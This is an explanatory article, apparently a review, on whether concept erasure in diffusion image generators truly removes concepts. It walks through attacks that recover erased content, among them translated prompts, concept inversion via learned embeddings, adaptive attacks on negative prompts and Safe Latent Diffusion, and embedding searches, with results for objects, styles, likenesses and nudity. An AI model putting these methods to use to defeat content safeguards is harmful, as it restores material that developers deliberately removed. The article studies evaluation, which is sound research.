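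Translation usually made the prompts less effective. For artists' styles, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 43.8% in translation for the original model, from 9.8% to 3.1% for ESD, and from 41.3% to 23.5% for Ablating Concepts. Celebrities were a partial exception, as the rate for Ablating Concepts rose from 2.2% to 12.8%, while the original model's rose only slightly, from 62.8% to 68.6%.

This is weak evidence that erasure carries over into other languages. Moon and colleagues left out ordinary objects, and most of their concepts are artists, celebrities and characters, whose names, such as Van Gogh, usually stay the same in these five languages. The translated prompts therefore often contained the name that the method had erased. A word that changes between languages, such as "church", would be a harder test.

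A low score on translated prompts may also mean that the model can't interpret the language. *SoS* (2026), which compares image generators across 14 languages, points out that most of the generators aren't advertised as multilingual.

### Where a concept ends

When a detector flags an image generated from a description of the erased concept, the model may have drawn the concept, it may have drawn something similar, or the detector may be wrong. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart without deciding what the concept includes.

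Fuchi and Takagi consider the ideal response to a prompt for an erased concept to be an image of something closely related. After erasure, a prompt for R2-D2 should produce a different robot, and a prompt for Monet's style should produce some other impressionist picture. By that standard, erasure of Mario would succeed if the description of him produced a generic plumber, although the image might still score some points for resemblance because the description specifies Mario's clothes.

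The description of Mario could therefore produce his likeness in two ways. The model could assemble a lookalike from the clothes and the mustache, using only its knowledge of plumbers and hats. Or the names of his world and his company could lead it to draw on what it learned from pictures of Mario, because captions often mention those names alongside his. Removing the names from the description would help distinguish the two explanations. So would testing an equally detailed description of an invented character, which would show how close a likeness the model can build from the parts alone.

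Style is an even harder case. Fuchi and Takagi show that a model meant to have Van Gogh's style erased produced it again when the prompt gave the subject of one of his best-known works. Kumari and colleagues had seen something similar with the title of a painting. This is a failure if the purpose was to stop imitations of Van Gogh. But a user who asks for a swirling night sky should get one, since neither the subject nor the swirls belong to him, and no detector can determine the point at which such an image becomes an imitation of his work.

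The long description of Van Gogh in *EMMA* raises the same difficulty. It lists places where he worked, things he painted and features of his brushwork. A model could match most of it with sunflowers, cypress trees and thick paint, all of which it should still be able to produce after erasure. Wei and colleagues want to know whether erasure removes a concept or only hides it at the surface, but an apparent failure of erasure on this prompt might mean only that the model follows instructions.

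With objects, the problem is mostly deciding how general the erased concept should be. A car is a vehicle, so a model that still draws cars hasn't erased "vehicle". Yet few people who ask for the removal of "vehicle" would want every car gone from street scenes. Moon and colleagues left objects out of their benchmark because they judged that categories as general as "car" are often unrealistic targets.

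Detector errors add to the uncertainty. Moon and colleagues' style detector was right on 82.5% of test images, so small differences between methods mean little. It is also suspicious that translated prompts for unsafe content succeeded slightly more often on the MACE models (35.4%) than on the original model (32.2%). The detector for unsafe content, Q16, is known for false alarms, and these MACE models followed ordinary prompts worse than any others in the comparison. At least some of the apparent recoveries may therefore be poor-quality images that Q16 wrongly flagged as unsafe.

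### The price of erasing more widely

Erasing a larger region around a concept's name can block reworded prompts, but that region also contains other concepts. Amara and colleagues found that Receler was the best method at blocking reworded prompts for objects and at blocking the names of artists, but it also cut the recognition of similar artists from 69.0% to 22.8%. UCE preserved most neighboring objects but let most synonyms through.

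The same method can favor either side of this trade-off. Xue and colleagues also tested UCE on objects. In their version, only 8.4% of the indirect phrases recovered the erased object, but recognition of neighboring objects fell from 80.6% to 14.6%. A low score on paraphrases is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score on neighboring objects.

Some of the damage is difficult to predict. After Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, they asked each model for ten photos of a banana. The original model produced a recognizable banana eight times, MACE four times, ESD twice and Receler once. An example from MACE shows the wrong color. Saha and colleagues found that properties can also move to the wrong object. When they erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model produced a wooden bird.

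Erasure methods can limit the damage by specifying what to remove and what to keep. Xue and colleagues use a language model to list phrases that mean the same as the target and related concepts to keep, then train on both lists. For objects, recognition of related concepts outside the training list stayed at 79.6%, almost the original level. Recognition of the target was 12.8% with listed phrases and 26.3% with unlisted ones, so the erasure carried over only partly to new wordings.

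*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) automates the search for related words. Its method repeatedly looks for triggers that still bring the concept back and removes them, as long as the model remains useful for other things. But it works with single entries in the text encoder's vocabulary and with template prompts, and the paper acknowledges that this is a limitation for concepts that depend on several words or on context. Mario's description is one such concept, because "plumber", "hat" and "mustache" are all words that the model must still be able to use.

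## Learning an embedding that brings the concept back

A paraphrase can use only words in the text encoder's vocabulary, and someone has to think of the right ones. An attacker who has downloaded the model can avoid both limits by using an optimizer to compute a new vector and giving it to the model in place of a word. Pham and colleagues named this attack concept inversion and used it on seven erasure methods, including several that had nearly perfect scores on prompts containing the concept's name.

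### How the attack finds a vector

Concept inversion applies textual inversion, a technique for personalizing image generators. For example, a user who wants pictures of their own dog supplies a few photographs, and the software learns a new "word" for that dog without changing the model. Pham and colleagues ran this procedure on models that had undergone concept erasure, using pictures of the concept each erasure was supposed to remove.

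To recover parachutes, for example, the attacker collects photographs of them. Pham and colleagues used 30 images per object. The attacker adds a placeholder word to the text encoder's vocabulary and puts it in a short prompt where "parachute" would normally go. The weights of the text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen. The software encodes one of the photographs as a latent, adds noise, and has the erased model predict that noise from the placeholder prompt. It then shifts the placeholder's vector slightly to reduce the prediction error, and repeats the process with newly sampled photographs, noise and timesteps. Pham and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps per object on a single GPU, with four images in each step.

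The objective is

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*(v), t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the placeholder's vector, and $c_*(v)$ is the text encoder's output for the prompt containing the placeholder. As before, $z$ is the latent of an example image, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $t$ is the timestep and $z_t$ is the noisy latent. The denoiser's prediction is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ now stands for the erased model's weights. The expression $\arg\min_v$ means the $v$ that gives the smallest average error, and $v_*$ is that vector.

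This is the same loss that trained the generator. Training adjusted $\theta$ to fit the images, but concept inversion adjusts only $v$, so it has to find an input for which the existing weights predict the noise in parachute pictures well.

The attacker then generates new images from random initial noise and a prompt containing the placeholder, without using the photographs again. The placeholder also works in longer prompts. When Pham and colleagues asked for the recovered concepts in various scenes, the erased models did about as well as the original one. They also found that textual inversion works much worse for concepts that were rare or missing in a model's training data, which suggests that the learned vector recovers something the model had learned before rather than teaching it something new.

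### Why a vector can do more than words

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens and stores a 768-number vector for each. A typed prompt can only use these stored vectors, but the placeholder can take any value in the same 768-dimensional space, including values far from every real token. Most erasure methods correct the model's predictions for a limited set of prompts made of real words, so their training leaves much of this space uncovered.

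A continuous embedding space is also easier to search than text, because an optimizer can move a vector slightly in the direction that lowers the error but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares both kinds of search on an ESD model with parachutes erased. A search for text prompts of 64 tokens succeeded 44.6% of the time, while two attacks that optimized embeddings succeeded 91.2% and 99.4% of the time.

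Learned embeddings do not always recover a concept more often than text prompts do. In *VisualErase*'s tests of Van Gogh's style, concept inversion succeeded 44% of the time against AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder on adversarial prompts, while none of five text attacks got above 2%. But against ESD, concept inversion succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 30% for P4D and 32% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Even on the original model, it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 76% for prompts with Van Gogh's name. One likely reason is that P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search again for every prompt, whereas concept inversion learns one vector and reuses it. A single vector can also specify less about an image than a long prompt can. An evaluator who runs only text attacks or only embedding attacks can therefore miss a weakness that the other kind would find.

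### Results for ten objects

Pham and colleagues repeated their object test with learned vectors. The test uses the ten classes of Imagenette, a set of easily recognized ImageNet categories. They learned a vector for each combination of class and erasure method, then generated 500 images from a prompt in which the placeholder replaced the object's name. An image counted as a recovery if the classifier's top prediction was the erased class. The table gives the percentage of recoveries, first with the object's name and then with the learned vector.

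| Method | Church | Parachute | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.8 → 87.4 | 0.0 → 94.2 | 0.2 → 60.1 |
| UCE | 10.0 → 82.2 | 1.6 → 94.2 | 2.9 → 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.4 → 72.6 | 0.0 → 92.4 | 0.04 → 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.0 → 93.4 | 3.9 → 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 56.2 → 65.6 | 22.6 → 78.6 | 10.6 → 40.3 |
| Negative prompt | 25.4 → 78.4 | 32.8 → 77.2 | 28.6 → 76.2 |
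| SLD (medium strength) | 20.6 → 72.0 | 52.8 → 95.8 | 23.0 → 79.5 |

When prompted with the object's name, the original model scored 79.6% for churches, 96.2% for parachutes and 77.9% on average. The vector therefore almost completely undid four of the five methods that change weights in the case of parachutes. Pham and colleagues had trained the Ablating Concepts model to draw a kangaroo in response to the erased object's name, yet the same weights produced recognizable parachutes in more than 90% of images when the prompt contained the learned vector. The training had given the name a new meaning but left the model's ability to draw a parachute largely intact.

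The percentages don't measure how much of the original knowledge survived. ESD's score for churches with the learned vector (87.4%) is higher than the original model's score with the name, and erasure can't have improved the model's knowledge of churches. A vector optimized on 30 chosen photographs can produce more typical churches than the name does. A better comparison would be with a vector learned the same way on the original model, but Pham and colleagues' object results compare the erased models only with the original model's response to the name.

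Selective Amnesia has the lowest average after the attack, but before the attack its church model still produced churches in 56.2% of images when the prompt named them. The attack added only 9.4 points because the erasure had removed little.

Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". This is close to the truth for most of the objects, but against the methods that change weights, where the attack averaged 40% to 60%, results differed greatly between classes. Against ESD, the attack recovered golf balls in only 28.6% of images, compared with 96.2% for the original model. Cassette players came back in 2.4% to 9.4% of images depending on the method, but this shows little because the original model scored only 6.4%. Excluding cassette players, the attack stayed below 10% for 5 of the remaining 63 combinations of method and object, three with Forget-Me-Not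 and two with Selective Amnesia.

Pham and colleagues argue that erasure methods act as input filters, lowering $P_\theta(x \mid y)$, the probability that the model produces an image $x$ of the concept given a prompt $y$, only for certain prompts. Real removal would mean lowering $P_\theta(x)$, the probability across all inputs. It can't be calculated directly, so a method has to choose some inputs to train on, and concept inversion searches the rest. The same attack also recovered artists' styles, celebrities' likenesses and nudity, though not equally well for every method.

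### What a failure can mean

The church model made with Forget-Me-Not scored 0.0% whether prompted with the name or the learned vector, which on its own suggests the concept was erased. The method did about as well on chain saws (0.2% after the attack) and English springers, a breed of dog (0.0%). But on six of the other seven classes, the attack succeeded in 59.0% to 93.4% of images. Cassette players were again the exception.

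Training had probably damaged the three resistant models as a whole, which would explain why Forget-Me-Not seemed to remove churches completely but left parachutes almost untouched. When Pham and colleagues gave the three models unrelated prompts, those images were bad too. A model that draws everything badly will also fail to draw a church, even if the concept hasn't been specifically erased. Forget-Me-Not had no published training settings for objects, so Pham and colleagues had tuned the length and speed of training themselves until the erasure seemed to work.

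Damage is only one possible reason for a low score. The optimizer may have stopped at a poor vector when a better one existed, or one vector may not be enough to specify the concept. The classifier may fail to recognize what the model drew, or the knowledge may really be gone. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs at least to test the model on unrelated prompts, repeat the search from other starting points, and look at the images. Another possible cause is an objective that doesn't match the way the model generates images, as with run-time guidance.

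### Changing the objective for run-time guidance

Plain concept inversion did not get past negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion, even though both leave the original weights untouched. With a negative prompt for the erased concept $c$, the program combines two predictions at each step:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right]$$

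The plain objective depends only on $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)$, the prediction for the prompt with the placeholder. If optimizing it yields an embedding that acts exactly like the word "church", the two predictions in the bracket are equal and cancel, whatever the guidance scale $\alpha$. This leaves the model's unguided prediction for "church", without the amplification that normally makes an image follow its prompt. Much the same cancellation happens when a user types the name itself, and doing so produced a recognizable church in 25.4% of images.

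Pham and colleagues therefore included the guidance in the objective. The new version compares the complete guided prediction, negative prompt and all, with the guided prediction that an unprotected model would make for the concept's name. It then adjusts the vector until the two agree. Setting them equal and rearranging gives the condition that the embedding has to meet:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) = \left(2 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

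The right-hand bracket is the push that the word "church" gives, compared with an empty prompt. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the factor in front is about 1.87, so the embedding must push in the same direction as "church" but almost twice as hard. This leaves a strong push after the program subtracts the negative prompt. The plain objective doesn't encourage this exaggeration, because fitting ordinary photographs of churches doesn't require it.

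Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) was harder to attack because its safety term at each step depends on the terms from earlier steps. An exact calculation would have to keep all of them in memory while adjusting the vector. Pham and colleagues instead approximated the term from 35 evenly spaced timesteps and learned a vector that offset it. They describe SLD as the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent. Its strongest setting resisted the attack best, they found, but could change the content of a picture entirely. At medium strength, however, SLD had the highest recovery rate in the table.

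An attack like this, designed around a particular erasure method, is called an adaptive attack. Anyone who has the weights can switch run-time guidance off, so this attack matters more as a warning to evaluators than as a practical threat. An evaluator who ran only the plain attack would have ranked negative prompts above ESD, even though negative prompts leave the weights unmodified and the concept still in them.

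### Optimizing the text encoder's output

Concept inversion adjusts one token's vector, which the text encoder then processes along with the rest of the prompt. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes two attacks that skip the encoder and optimize the prompt embedding that the denoiser receives. The first uses Pham and colleagues' objective, which matches the denoiser's prediction to the noise added to example images. The second matches it to the original model's prediction for the concept's name, so it requires a copy of that model.

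The original model generated the 100 example images from a prompt naming the concept. Each attack produced 500 embeddings for each erased model, and the researchers generated one image from each. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the erased object.

| Method | Church: name | Church: match noise | Church: match original | Parachute: name | Parachute: match noise | Parachute: match original |
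|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.8 | – | – | 84.0 | – | – |
| ESD | 20.2 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 91.2 | 99.4 |
| EraseDiff | 4.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| SPM | 84.6 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 29.8 | 73.6 | 46.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.6 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 46.6 | 44.8 |
| ScissorHands | 1.0 | 22.8 | 64.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

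SalUn retrains only the weights most closely connected with the concept, SPM adds small modules to the denoiser, and EraseDiff balances forgetting the concept against keeping everything else. For churches, the attacks had success rates of at least 95% against every method except ScissorHands. They did about as well on Van Gogh's style, where the lowest of twelve success rates was 91.4%.

ScissorHands resets the weights that matter most to the concept and then retrains the model to restore its other abilities. It resisted both attacks on parachutes. On churches, changing the objective raised the success rate from 22.8% to 64.6%, so testing with only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the erasure. On garbage trucks, the second objective succeeded less often than the first (3.8% against 18.0%). Both attacks recovered nudity more than 80% of the time. The parachute result could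 reflect real removal or the kind of general damage seen in the Forget-Me-Not models. Only a test on unrelated prompts can rule out such damage.

The AdvUnlearn row tests the attacks themselves. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, which these attacks bypass, so they are attacking the original denoiser. The original encoder's embedding for the name makes that denoiser produce parachutes in 84.0% of images, but the embeddings found by the searches did so in only 46.6% and 44.8%. Because the searches can miss a better embedding that is known to exist, a rate well below the original model's can't by itself show that an erasure method removed anything. The rates of 1.2% and 4.8% for ScissorHands are still unusually low.

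### Where the attacker learns the embedding

Weng and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on access to the erased model. They used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image set that includes airplanes, ships and frogs. They generated reference images with the original model and learned a separate embedding from each image. The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the erased class.

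| Method | Name in the prompt | Embedding learned on the erased model | Embedding learned on the original model | Same, with noise added to the reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 91.1 | 41.2 | 74.0 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 90.4 | 35.7 | 54.2 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 56.0 | 12.4 | Slightly higher |

An embedding learned on the original model can end up close to the concept's ordinary name, because the name still works there, and the erasure then affects both in similar ways. On the erased model, the name no longer lowers the error, so the optimizer has to find a different embedding. The last column fits this explanation. Weng and colleagues added noise to the reference images to make the learned embeddings drift in meaning, and these embeddings got past ESD and UCE much more often.

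Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, held up better than the other two methods, but 56.0% is still a high rate for a model from which the object was supposed to be erased. Training against learned embeddings works better. STEREO, which alternates between finding such embeddings and erasing them, held concept inversion to 4% on Van Gogh's style in the *VisualErase* tests. *VisualErase*'s own method, which trains on pairs of images with and without the concept, held it to 0%. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes STEREO's resistance to its training against learned embeddings and notes that the method requires a lot of computation. The paper's own method, S-GRACE, withstands several text attacks, but concept inversion still often succeeds against it.

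All of these rates come from versions of Stable Diffusion. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, 2025) reports that existing attacks are much less effective on newer generators such as Flux, which have a different architecture, and introduces an attack designed for these generators. If plain concept inversion failed on an erased Flux model, the failure could as plausibly come from the attack's poor fit to the architecture as from successful erasure.

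## Does a learned embedding recover the concept or teach it?

Concept inversion can make models draw parachutes again after they have stopped drawing them by name, but it learns its vector from photographs of parachutes. The model might have lost the concept, and the vector might reintroduce it. Textual inversion, the technique behind the attack, is designed to do something like this, and Pham and colleagues describe it as "injecting" a concept into the model's vocabulary. If the vector supplied the concept, a high success rate would be evidence about the photographs and the optimizer, not about what the erasure left behind.

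Pham and colleagues also saw that if inversion could produce concepts a generator had never learned, then even a model trained on perfectly filtered data might fail the test, and no erasure method could be expected to pass it.

### How much a vector can carry

A learned vector for Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, this is about 1.5 kilobytes, which is far too little to store 30 photographs but enough for about 1,500 characters of text. A description of that length could explain a parachute quite well to someone who had never seen one. The vector might therefore carry instructions for assembling a parachute out of other things the model can draw.

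The same group also experimented with much smaller inputs. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with "prompts" of only eight numbers. They then erased the digit 0 in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model to draw the other nine digits when prompted for a 0. In the second, they fine-tuned a copy to draw only zeros, calculated how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change (the "task vector") from the original weights.

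The inputs were so small that they didn't need an optimizer and could try all $L^8$ combinations of $L$ evenly spaced values for each of the eight numbers. At $L = 5$ there are 390,625 prompts, and picking one takes fewer than 19 bits, which isn't enough to describe the shape of a digit. Yet the best of these prompts made the fine-tuned model draw a zero with very high probability, so the shape must have come from the weights. The model edited with the task vector was much less likely to draw a zero at every $L$ they tried.

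Even this result doesn't show that the weights retained information specific to zeros, because a network that can draw a 6, an 8 and a 9 can already draw most of the curves in a zero.

### Concepts missing from the training data

A more direct test is to run inversion on a concept that the model never learned. Pham and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they tried textual inversion on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four film and game characters. They searched LAION-5B, the web collection that Stable Diffusion's training images came from, for pictures resembling each character. They found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or no pictures of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two.

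Some characters may be harder to draw than others, so in the second experiment Pham and colleagues kept the target the same and changed the model. They trained two diffusion models on MNIST from scratch, one on all ten digits and one without any zeros. When they used inversion to try to generate a zero with each model, the one trained without zeros did worse.

Both results favor recovery, but they are hard to apply to the percentages in the attack papers. Pham and colleagues present the results as sample images, without success rates, for only four characters and one digit. Inversion also did "worse" on the missing concepts, so it may have partly worked. If so, some of the success on an erased model could come from the photographs, and these experiments don't measure how much.

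The range of the training data also matters. The MNIST model trained without zeros had only nine other digits to build from, whereas Stable Diffusion learned from a vast range of subjects. Pham and colleagues (2024) discuss "model innocence", the idea that a safe model should behave like one that never saw any unsafe examples. They point out that an innocent model may still be unsafe, because a sufficiently advanced one could derive a forbidden category from related ideas and the concept of negation. Churches may be even easier to derive, since a generator that had seen town halls, towers, pointed windows and crosses, but never a church, could probably combine them into a building that a classifier would label a church.

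The test with film characters is somewhat reassuring here because it used the large model. Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 are both variants of Spider-Man, yet the model's knowledge of related characters didn't make up for the missing pictures. But the result may carry over better to other characters than to broad classes of objects such as churches, because a character needs a particular costume, while any recognizable church will do.

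A later study, *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025), examined what the vector produced at different points of the optimization. After about 50 steps, it typically produced a more general version of the target, such as an ordinary cat for Grumpy Cat or a generic robot for R2-D2, and the specific character appeared later. On a model that had never seen R2-D2, the search would presumably reach the generic robot and then progress much more slowly, which would fit the poor results for the rare film characters.

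### Using the embedding on the original model

Pham and colleagues learned embeddings on models with Van Gogh's style erased, then used them in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The embeddings produced his style there too, so they concluded that erasure had only moved the concept to a different place in the embedding space.

The embedding would work in the original model if it pointed to knowledge that both models share. It would also work if it carried a description of thick, swirling brushwork, because both models could follow that description. The original model knows Van Gogh's style, so its success with the embedding can't show whether the erased model still knows it.

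A failed transfer is just as ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues erased celebrities' likenesses by changing only the cross-attention matrices. Inversion still succeeded on 57% to 73% of images for the three people they tested, but the learned vectors did not produce the likeness in the original model. The transfer failed only for likenesses, not for the other kinds of concept they tested. They think inversion reconstructs the target from what the model retains about closely related concepts. If so, the attack recovers some knowledge, but not an intact concept that the edit had merely hidden.

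There is another explanation, in which the concept is intact. Suppose that $c$ is the embedding of the concept's name, and that the edit replaces a cross-attention matrix $W$ with $W'$. An attacker may find an embedding $u$ for which

$$W'u = Wc$$

The edited layer then gives the same output as the original layer gave for the name, and the rest of the denoiser can draw the person as before. In the original model, the same embedding gives $Wu$, which is usually different from $Wc$, so that model may draw someone else. A real denoiser has many such matrices, and one embedding is unlikely to satisfy the equation for all of them, but it may come close enough. A vector that works only in the edited model could therefore indicate either reconstruction or complete recovery.

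### When a working embedding must exist

For some erased models, it is clear before anyone runs an attack that a learned embedding would recover the concept rather than teach it. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the original encoder's embedding for the word "church" is certain to produce churches if an attacker can feed it in directly.

Searches can still miss such an embedding, as the parachute results for AdvUnlearn showed, so a lower success rate doesn't mean a model retains less of the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the two embedding attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* succeeded 92.8% and 92.0% of the time on AdvUnlearn, compared with 99.8% for both on ESD. Yet ESD's denoiser can hardly retain more of the style than AdvUnlearn's, which is untouched.

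Concept inversion has no such guarantee, because its learned vector still passes through the retrained encoder, which might make every vector harmless. Nguyen and colleagues report that it nevertheless recovered Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn 83% of the time, a much higher rate than in the *VisualErase* tests. A success shows that the retrained encoder still gives access to the denoiser's knowledge, while a failure would show only that concept inversion couldn't reach that knowledge through the encoder.

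### Many embeddings for one concept

Embeddings that recover an erased concept turn up throughout the embedding space, whereas one might expect the attack to keep finding the same vector if the concept had survived at a single hidden location. Pham and colleagues ran textual inversion for Van Gogh's style while keeping the learned vector at a set degree of similarity to his name. The original model produced the style over a wide range of similarities and failed only gradually as the vectors got very far from the name. The model erased with ESD did not produce the style for vectors near the name but still did for more distant ones, so the erasure seems to have changed the model's response in a limited region.

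*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes searches on ESD that started from many points, some close to the embedding of a prompt for Van Gogh's style and others taken from strings of random characters. The researchers found a working embedding nearby in every region they sampled. Searches on the original model looked much the same, except that those starting close to the prompt stayed closer to it than they did on ESD.

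The abundance of solutions may mean that the style remains within easy reach almost everywhere, or that small, carefully chosen changes to the embedding can make the denoiser draw almost anything. If they can do that, finding an embedding that produces a Van Gogh is weak evidence that the model retained his style. These searches adjusted the embedding of the whole prompt, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 positions of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. That leaves much more room for a description than a single token does. Running the same search for a style the model had never learned would distinguish between the two readings, but the paper doesn't include that test.

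Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence by erasing the embeddings as they found them. They learned vectors for five concepts on the original model and used Ablating Concepts to erase one vector for each. Other vectors from the same run, with a cosine similarity to the erased vector of between 0.6 and 1, stopped working too. (A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 that they are at right angles.) A new inversion then brought the concept back with a vector whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

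They repeated this cycle several times and got a new working vector each time. To see how new each one really was, they put the first $t$ vectors in a matrix $S_t$ and calculated

$$c_{tj} = \cos\left(x_j,\; S_t(S_t^\top S_t)^{-1}S_t^\top x_j\right)$$

for every later vector $x_j$. The long expression is the part of $x_j$ that one can build by adding together multiples of the earlier vectors. The average passed 0.6 once there were three earlier vectors. Three seemed to cover most of what the search would find next, so Nguyen and colleagues tried erasing several at once, using the procedure from STEREO. After they erased two vectors together, inversion still succeeded 85.32% of the time. After they erased three, it succeeded 3.21% of the time.

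This is hard to explain if the learned embedding gets the concept mainly from the photographs. The attacker had the same kind of images and the same optimizer in both cases, and could have encoded the same description in a fourth vector. The attack stopped working because the model had changed, so its success must have depended heavily on something in the model.

General damage might explain the drop, because STEREO lowers image quality. FID, a common measure of quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. In the paper's comparison on Van Gogh's style, STEREO's FID was 28.04, while the original model's was 17.04. But the *SuMa* method, which redirects the learned vectors to a similar concept, kept FID at 17.18 and still held inversion to 5%. So inversion evidently can't teach Van Gogh's style to every generator that produces good images.

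These models still aren't a substitute for one that never learned the style. Their training redirected the kind of embedding that inversion finds, which may make them harder to teach than such a model would be.

### A generator trained only on photographs

The closest study to the missing comparison comes from work on copyright. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether a generator must be trained on paintings to imitate them. They trained a model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on 9.11 million captioned photographs after removing art with keywords and an image-similarity filter. They checked 10,000 of the filtered images by hand and found 71 that contained artwork, such as sculptures and logos, but no paintings.

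They then ran textual inversion with paintings by Van Gogh, following the experiments of Pham and colleagues. The learned embedding produced his style on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not on Blank Canvas Diffusion.

The model did learn the styles from the same paintings when Ren and colleagues let the training change its weights. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a network's weight matrices, on 9 to 50 paintings for each of 17 artists. When asked which images better matched the artist's style, 76.2% of participants in a user study chose these results over those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The paintings therefore contained enough information to learn the styles, but an embedding alone failed to supply them.

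StyleAligned, another method that leaves the weights unchanged, gave a similar result. It copies a style by sharing attention between the new image and a reference image during generation. Its style similarity score was 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with Blank Canvas Diffusion. When the weights don't change, imitation seems to rely a good deal on what the model has already learned about art.

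The inversion test is less conclusive than it looks. Ren and colleagues show sample images for one artist and give no success rate. They also replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained only on language, because CLIP learns from images and might have brought in knowledge of art. This change made the model less likely to know about art, but also less like Stable Diffusion, and textual inversion might work badly with BERT whatever the concept. Successfully inverting something the model did know, such as a type of building, would have ruled that out. The training set was also far smaller than the 600 million images they give for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model had fewer things to combine.

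### The control an evaluator should run

To find out how much of a success rate is recovery, an evaluator should run the same attack on a model that never saw the concept. That model should have the same architecture and text encoder as the erased one, and the same training data apart from images of the concept. The attacker should use the same example images and the same number of optimization steps on both. If $r_E$ is the success rate on the erased model and $r_N$ the rate on the model that never saw the concept, then only the difference,

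$$r_E - r_N$$

counts as evidence of recovered knowledge. Pham and colleagues recovered churches from ESD in 87.4% of images. If a generator trained without churches reached 10% under the same attack, 77.4 points of that result would be due to what ESD had kept. If it reached 60%, only 27.4 points would be.

The invented figures below show how the comparison can change the meaning of a result.

| Never-trained model | Erased model | What the result suggests |
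|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | The erased model kept a great deal of knowledge about the concept |
| 80% | 85% | The attack can teach the concept, so its success says little about the erasure |
| 5% | 7% | This attack recovered almost nothing |
| 40% | 5% | The erased model blocks the concept more strongly than ignorance would |

The attack must use the same effort on both models, because more effort makes it more likely that the embedding teaches the concept. Pham and colleagues ran five times as many optimization steps for likenesses as for objects, so a control adequate for their object results would be too weak for their likeness results. Repeating the comparison with fewer images and steps would also help, because even if both models reach 90% after a long search, the erased one may get there much sooner.

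The evaluator also has to decide what "never saw" means. A dataset without churches could still contain cathedrals, chapels and distant steeples in pictures of towns. Leaving these in is reasonable if the erasure was meant to spare them, but comparison with the control then measures knowledge of churches beyond what those pictures provide. The evaluator should test the attack on a concept the control model does know. Otherwise a low score could mean that inversion doesn't work on that model at all, a doubt that applies to Blank Canvas Diffusion.

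An untrained network with random weights is the wrong comparison for concept inversion, although it would take little compute. Inversion would almost certainly fail on it because it can't draw anything, so nearly every erased model would seem to retain the concept by contrast. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a random network to check a different attack, which searches for initial noise. An unconstrained search could reproduce the target pictures even there, which exposed a real flaw in noise searches.

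Training a proper control takes a lot of computing time. Ren and colleagues needed 11,432 hours of graphics-processor time for their model, and they estimated 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. An evaluator without those resources could instead run the attack on the erased model with a concept that is missing from its training data, as with Spider-Man 2099. A building type or painter's style that the original model demonstrably can't draw would be a suitable match for churches or Van Gogh. Some concepts are harder to draw than others, so the evaluator should use several and treat the highest success rate as a rough estimate of what the attack can teach.

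## Searching for prompts with the erased model's own denoiser

A learned vector holds more than 12,000 bits, which can be enough to teach a model something about a parachute, while three tokens from Stable Diffusion 1.4's vocabulary hold only about 47. If a prompt made of ordinary tokens recovers an erased concept, it is therefore harder to argue that the prompt taught the model that concept. Such a prompt can also be typed into any text box.

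Three white-box attacks, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD, search for prompts that recover an erased concept. They use the erased model's denoiser to score candidates and its gradients to improve them.

### Turning gradients into tokens

Three tokens can form more than 100 trillion combinations, so generating an image for each is infeasible. Concept inversion can instead adjust its vector in small steps, but the final vector almost never matches a real token.

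Rounding the vector to the nearest token only at the end can undo all of the optimizer's progress. Rounding after every step is no better, because one small step usually leaves the vector closest to the token it started from, so the search stays on the same token.

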